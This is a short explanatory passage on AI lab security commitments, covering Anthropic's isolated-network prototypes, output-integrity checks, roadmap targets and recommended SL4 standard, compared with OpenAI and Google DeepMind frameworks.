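In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff down, although it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and aims to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. In October it also added goals for platform security and for the physical security of its data centres.

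Another prototype checks that the company's answers to users come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to protect the integrity of the answers, but Brown and colleagues cite similar checks as a way to make it harder for a thief to hide stolen data in a model's output.

Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry than it claims in its own roadmap. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's current policy, says Anthropic recommends SL4, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

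OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found few details of that security. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as Nevo described it, planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal groups, insiders or states.
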